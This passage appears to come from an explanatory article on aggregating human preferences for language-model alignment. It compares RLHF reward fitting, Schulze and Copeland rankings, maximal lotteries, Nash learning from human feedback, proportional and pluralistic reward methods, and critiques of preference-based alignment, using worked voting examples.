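C is the best response, but suppose the starting model almost never writes it, so in practice the policy can choose only between A and B. A has an average utility of 0.099 and B has 0.01, and 72 per cent of users would choose A over B. But if C appears in comparisons 1,000 times as often as A or B, the fitted rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how each does against C. B wins 1 per cent of its comparisons with C because of its committed supporters, while A wins 0.5 per cent. B therefore gets the higher reward, and RLHF trains the policy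 towards B even though its average utility is about a tenth of A's.

With enough votes on each pair, the Schulze order is C > A > B. It ranks A above B, as most users do, because it doesn't depend on how often C appears.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that this mismatch causes the exponential growth, which is not a fundamental property of RLHF. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. In a representative case, ignoring logarithmic factors, its distortion grows in proportion to βK, where K limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. If the two frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate.

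In its plain-language summary, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further and claims that a matched RLHF model can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". A bound proportional to β doesn't support that claim when β is large. But the reply still weakens the case against reward fitting for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses, as Ouyang and colleagues did. That case applies more strongly to teams that reuse a public reward model, since the comparisons behind it probably came from other models.

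### Distances instead of utilities

Another model places annotators and responses in a space, where a greater distance between them means the response suits the annotator less. Annotators rank responses from nearest to farthest, without error. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, proves that the distortion of both Schulze and ranked pairs grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of responses. For large m, it lies between about 0.71√m and 2.83√m. Copeland's distortion is at most 5, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3.

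Schulze does worse here because its paths can be long. A Copeland winner can reach any other response through at most two majority wins, but a Schulze winner may need many. Kempe shows that if each response in a chain of k beats or ties the next, the first response's total distance from the voters is at most 2k − 1 times the last's. The winner can be much worse than the best response only if nearly everyone prefers the best response. Then every link in the winner's path is also nearly unanimous, so Kempe can replace runs of links with single majority wins, leaving a chain whose length is proportional to √m.

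Cycles again cause the extra loss. A Condorcet winner beats the best response directly, so k is 2 and the ratio is at most 3. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) reports that ranked pairs also keeps the ratio to at most 3 if no majority cycle contains more than four responses. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) gives examples with longer cycles in which the distortion of both ranked pairs and Schulze approaches 5.

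| Model | Schulze and ranked pairs | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted utilities, votes without errors | No limit | No limit |
| Utilities from 0 to 1, Bradley–Terry votes | At most 2D, about β | At most 2D, about β |
| Distances, votes without errors | Grows with √m | At most 5 |

For language models, the second row is probably the most relevant. The distance model rules out ordinary disagreements because, as Gölz and colleagues point out, it implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y. But a secular user and a religious user could both like a short reply to a bereaved person and disagree about a prayer.

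### A lottery over responses

When majorities form a cycle, a developer could train a policy to give several responses with chosen probabilities instead of favouring one. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average majority margin. The margin is averaged over many pairs of responses, with one response in each pair drawn from each distribution.

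For the original nine annotators, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. Each response must break even against the lottery, which requires

- 3b − c = 0 for A
- 5c − 3a = 0 for B
- a − 5b = 0 for C

So c is three times b and a is five times b. The probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 5/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 3/9.

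In a cycle of three, the lottery selects each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C comes last in both the Schulze order and the Borda count, but the lottery selects it a third of the time because C beats A, the response it selects most often. The lottery selects B least often because C beats A only narrowly.

The lottery doesn't have to disregard any majority, and it gives a Condorcet winner probability 1. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* adds that the lottery is independent of clones and is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies adapted versions of Arrow's main conditions.

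Near-duplicates can still change a maximal lottery, but sometimes less drastically than they change a Schulze order. In the earlier example of very close votes, adding the paraphrase B′ moves A from first to last in the Schulze order. In the maximal lottery, it lowers A's probability from 1 to one half, and B and B′ share the rest.

In other cases the lottery is less stable than the Schulze order. If one of the two annotators who rank C > A > B switches to A > C > B, A becomes the Condorcet winner. The Schulze order stays A > B > C, but C's probability in the lottery drops from a third to zero.

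A lottery also gives little information about the responses it leaves out. For the 25 annotators and four responses, it chooses C with probability 7/13, A with 5/13, B with 1/13 and D never, although D beats B by 18 to 7. The probabilities are therefore not quality scores, and a reward must still separate mediocre responses from bad ones.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to policies. Developers first train a preference model to predict the chance that a person prefers the first of two responses. Because the model compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each separately, it can represent a cycle. Two policies then play a game in which each writes a response and the preference model predicts the winner. Training aims for an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, the policy's opponents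 are usually versions of itself.

For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no Kullback–Leibler penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. With a penalty, both players must stay close to the starting model. The equilibrium policy then wins at least half the time on average against every policy equally close to the starting model, including the one with the highest average utility. Applying the inequality from Gölz and colleagues to those two policies gives a distortion of at most D. This guarantee doesn't depend on which responses appeared most often in the comparisons, unlike the corresponding result for reward fitting.

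*Jackpot!* compared Nash learning with standard RLHF in controlled experiments. The experiments covered a majority favourite that loses under Borda, a cycle in which three people rank three colours in rotation, and an extra option that shouldn't affect the choice. Nash learning followed the majority, handled cyclic preferences in a principled way, and was more robust to the irrelevant option. These results support the theory's predictions about what training will produce. Because the cases were designed, they don't show how often such conflicts arise in real chatbot data or whether users would prefer the resulting model.

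The main practical drawback of a preference model is that it gives developers no single reward to inspect. For eight responses, a reward model gives eight scores, which a developer can sort and check for obvious mistakes, while a preference model gives 28 pairwise predictions, which may contain cycles. A developer can also reuse a reward model to filter data or pick the best of several drafts, but a preference model needs an extra rule to turn its predictions into a choice.

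The policy may also be less predictable for users, because two people with the same question could get opposite answers. Ordinary language models also vary their answers, but this policy is trained to vary them, so making it more deterministic would undo that training. For a medical question, a developer might reasonably prefer one consistent answer from a Schulze order, even if a narrow majority would choose differently.

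Nash learning also doesn't help the 49 annotators in the first example when votes are free of errors. A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery chooses it every time.

### Giving minorities a share

Proportional methods aim to produce each response about as often as people rank it first. A random dictatorship would do this exactly, but Kim and colleagues proved that pairwise vote shares don't determine how many people rank each response first. The vote shares do give an upper limit, because everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival. A response's share of first choices therefore cannot exceed its lowest pairwise vote share.

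Kim and colleagues' method makes each response's probability proportional to this ceiling. For the nine annotators, the ceilings are 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C, which add up to 1 and match the shares of first choices. The example with 25 annotators shows that the method is only approximately proportional. The ceilings there are 11/25 for A, 7/25 for B, 10/25 for C and 8/25 for D. Dividing each by their sum gives A a probability of 31 per cent, although only 16 per cent of annotators rank it first, and C a probability of 28 per cent, although 40 per cent rank it first.

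A developer can also adjust the method to favour responses with higher ceilings more strongly, which moves the result gradually from proportional shares towards a Condorcet winner. This lets the developer set the trade-off explicitly, whereas a Schulze order always favours the majority, and the scale of the rewards determines how strongly.

In the 51–49 example, the proportional policy writes A 51 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent, giving an expected total utility of 49.56, compared with 28.05 under majority rule. But a proportional policy can do poorly when there are many responses. Alipour and Goyal show that under Bradley–Terry voting, the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of responses, because each person's favourite may be useless to everyone else. A proportional policy can also give a share to an answer that most people strongly oppose.

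### Several rewards, or different answers for different people

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by four of the authors of the survey by Halpern and colleagues, proposes a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. Each reward model has a consistent order, but together they can reproduce a cycle. For the nine annotators, the set would contain three:

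- A > B > C, with weight 4/9
- B > C > A, with weight 3/9
- C > A > B, with weight 2/9

These weights reproduce all three vote counts exactly, which no single Bradley–Terry reward can do. The method doesn't require data on anyone's demographic group. A developer could use the set of rewards to show users several answers, write a compromise, let each user choose a perspective, or pick one reward at random for each conversation.

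The developer can still inspect each reward, but there are more to inspect, and someone has to decide how to use them. The same vote shares may also fit more than one set of rewards. For example, the two-person panels in the discussion of random dictatorship had the same vote shares but different first choices, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which panel's rankings the rewards should follow.

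If the developer knows something about each user, the policy can differ between groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer defines in advance and that may overlap. The method learns one policy that adjusts to a user's groups. Given enough data, it guarantees that no group's distortion exceeds D, measured against the best single policy for that group. It needs only one comparison per person, and the amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups. Covering a very small group takes many more participants overall, because few of them will belong to it.

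The team tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used separate ratings to measure the results. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is a favourable case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's.

| Method | Nine annotators: A, B, C | 51–49 example: A, B | Expected total utility in the 51–49 example |
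|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the Schulze winner | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 28.05 |
| Maximal lottery | 56%, 11%, 33% | 100%, 0% | 28.05 |
| Proportional policy | 44%, 33%, 22% | 51%, 49% | 49.56 |
| Each person's favourite | 44%, 33%, 22% | 51%, 49% | 77.05 |

Giving each person their favourite produces the highest total in the 51–49 example, more than the 71.95 from giving everyone B. It also removes much of the need to aggregate preferences. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation is also unsuitable when an answer affects others, as with advice on getting round a neighbour's security system.

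### Are preferences the right material?

All these methods assume that a model should give people what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference between two answers doesn't capture the meaning of the values behind it. Someone might choose a gentle reply over a frank one out of kindness, fear or habit, and the label would be the same. Some values may also not be comparable on one scale, so a forced choice could record a ranking that the person doesn't have.

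Their objection also concerns what a model ought to do. Rational choice theory can test whether preferences are consistent, but not whether they are acceptable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related argument that RLHF rests on a gap between "is" and "ought", because the fact that people chose an answer doesn't establish that a model should give it. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, also cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique when it links RLHF to the idea of satisfying preferences.

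Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A medical assistant, for example, might have to explain a serious risk even if most patients would rather not hear about it.

One reply is that people also disagree about standards. In Constitutional AI, a written list of principles guides training. Halpern and colleagues argue that choosing these principles is itself a form of preference aggregation, and that someone still has to settle conflicts between them. If one majority ranks candour above kindness, another ranks kindness above autonomy, and a third ranks autonomy above candour, the majority preferences again form a cycle. Negotiation might resolve it by changing people's minds or producing a new option. If it doesn't, the group still needs a decision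 rule, which could be the Schulze method.

Developers could also keep the comparisons but ask annotators which answer better meets an agreed standard, rather than which one they like. The Schulze calculation would be the same, and annotators could skip pairs they considered impossible to compare. But training a single reward would still put those responses on one scale, so this answers only part of the objection about incomparable values.

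The reply also does little to answer the objection about unacceptable preferences. If every annotator ranks all the responses and puts a flattering answer above an accurate one, the Schulze order will also rank the flattering answer higher. Ranking the accurate answer higher would require a standard from outside the vote.
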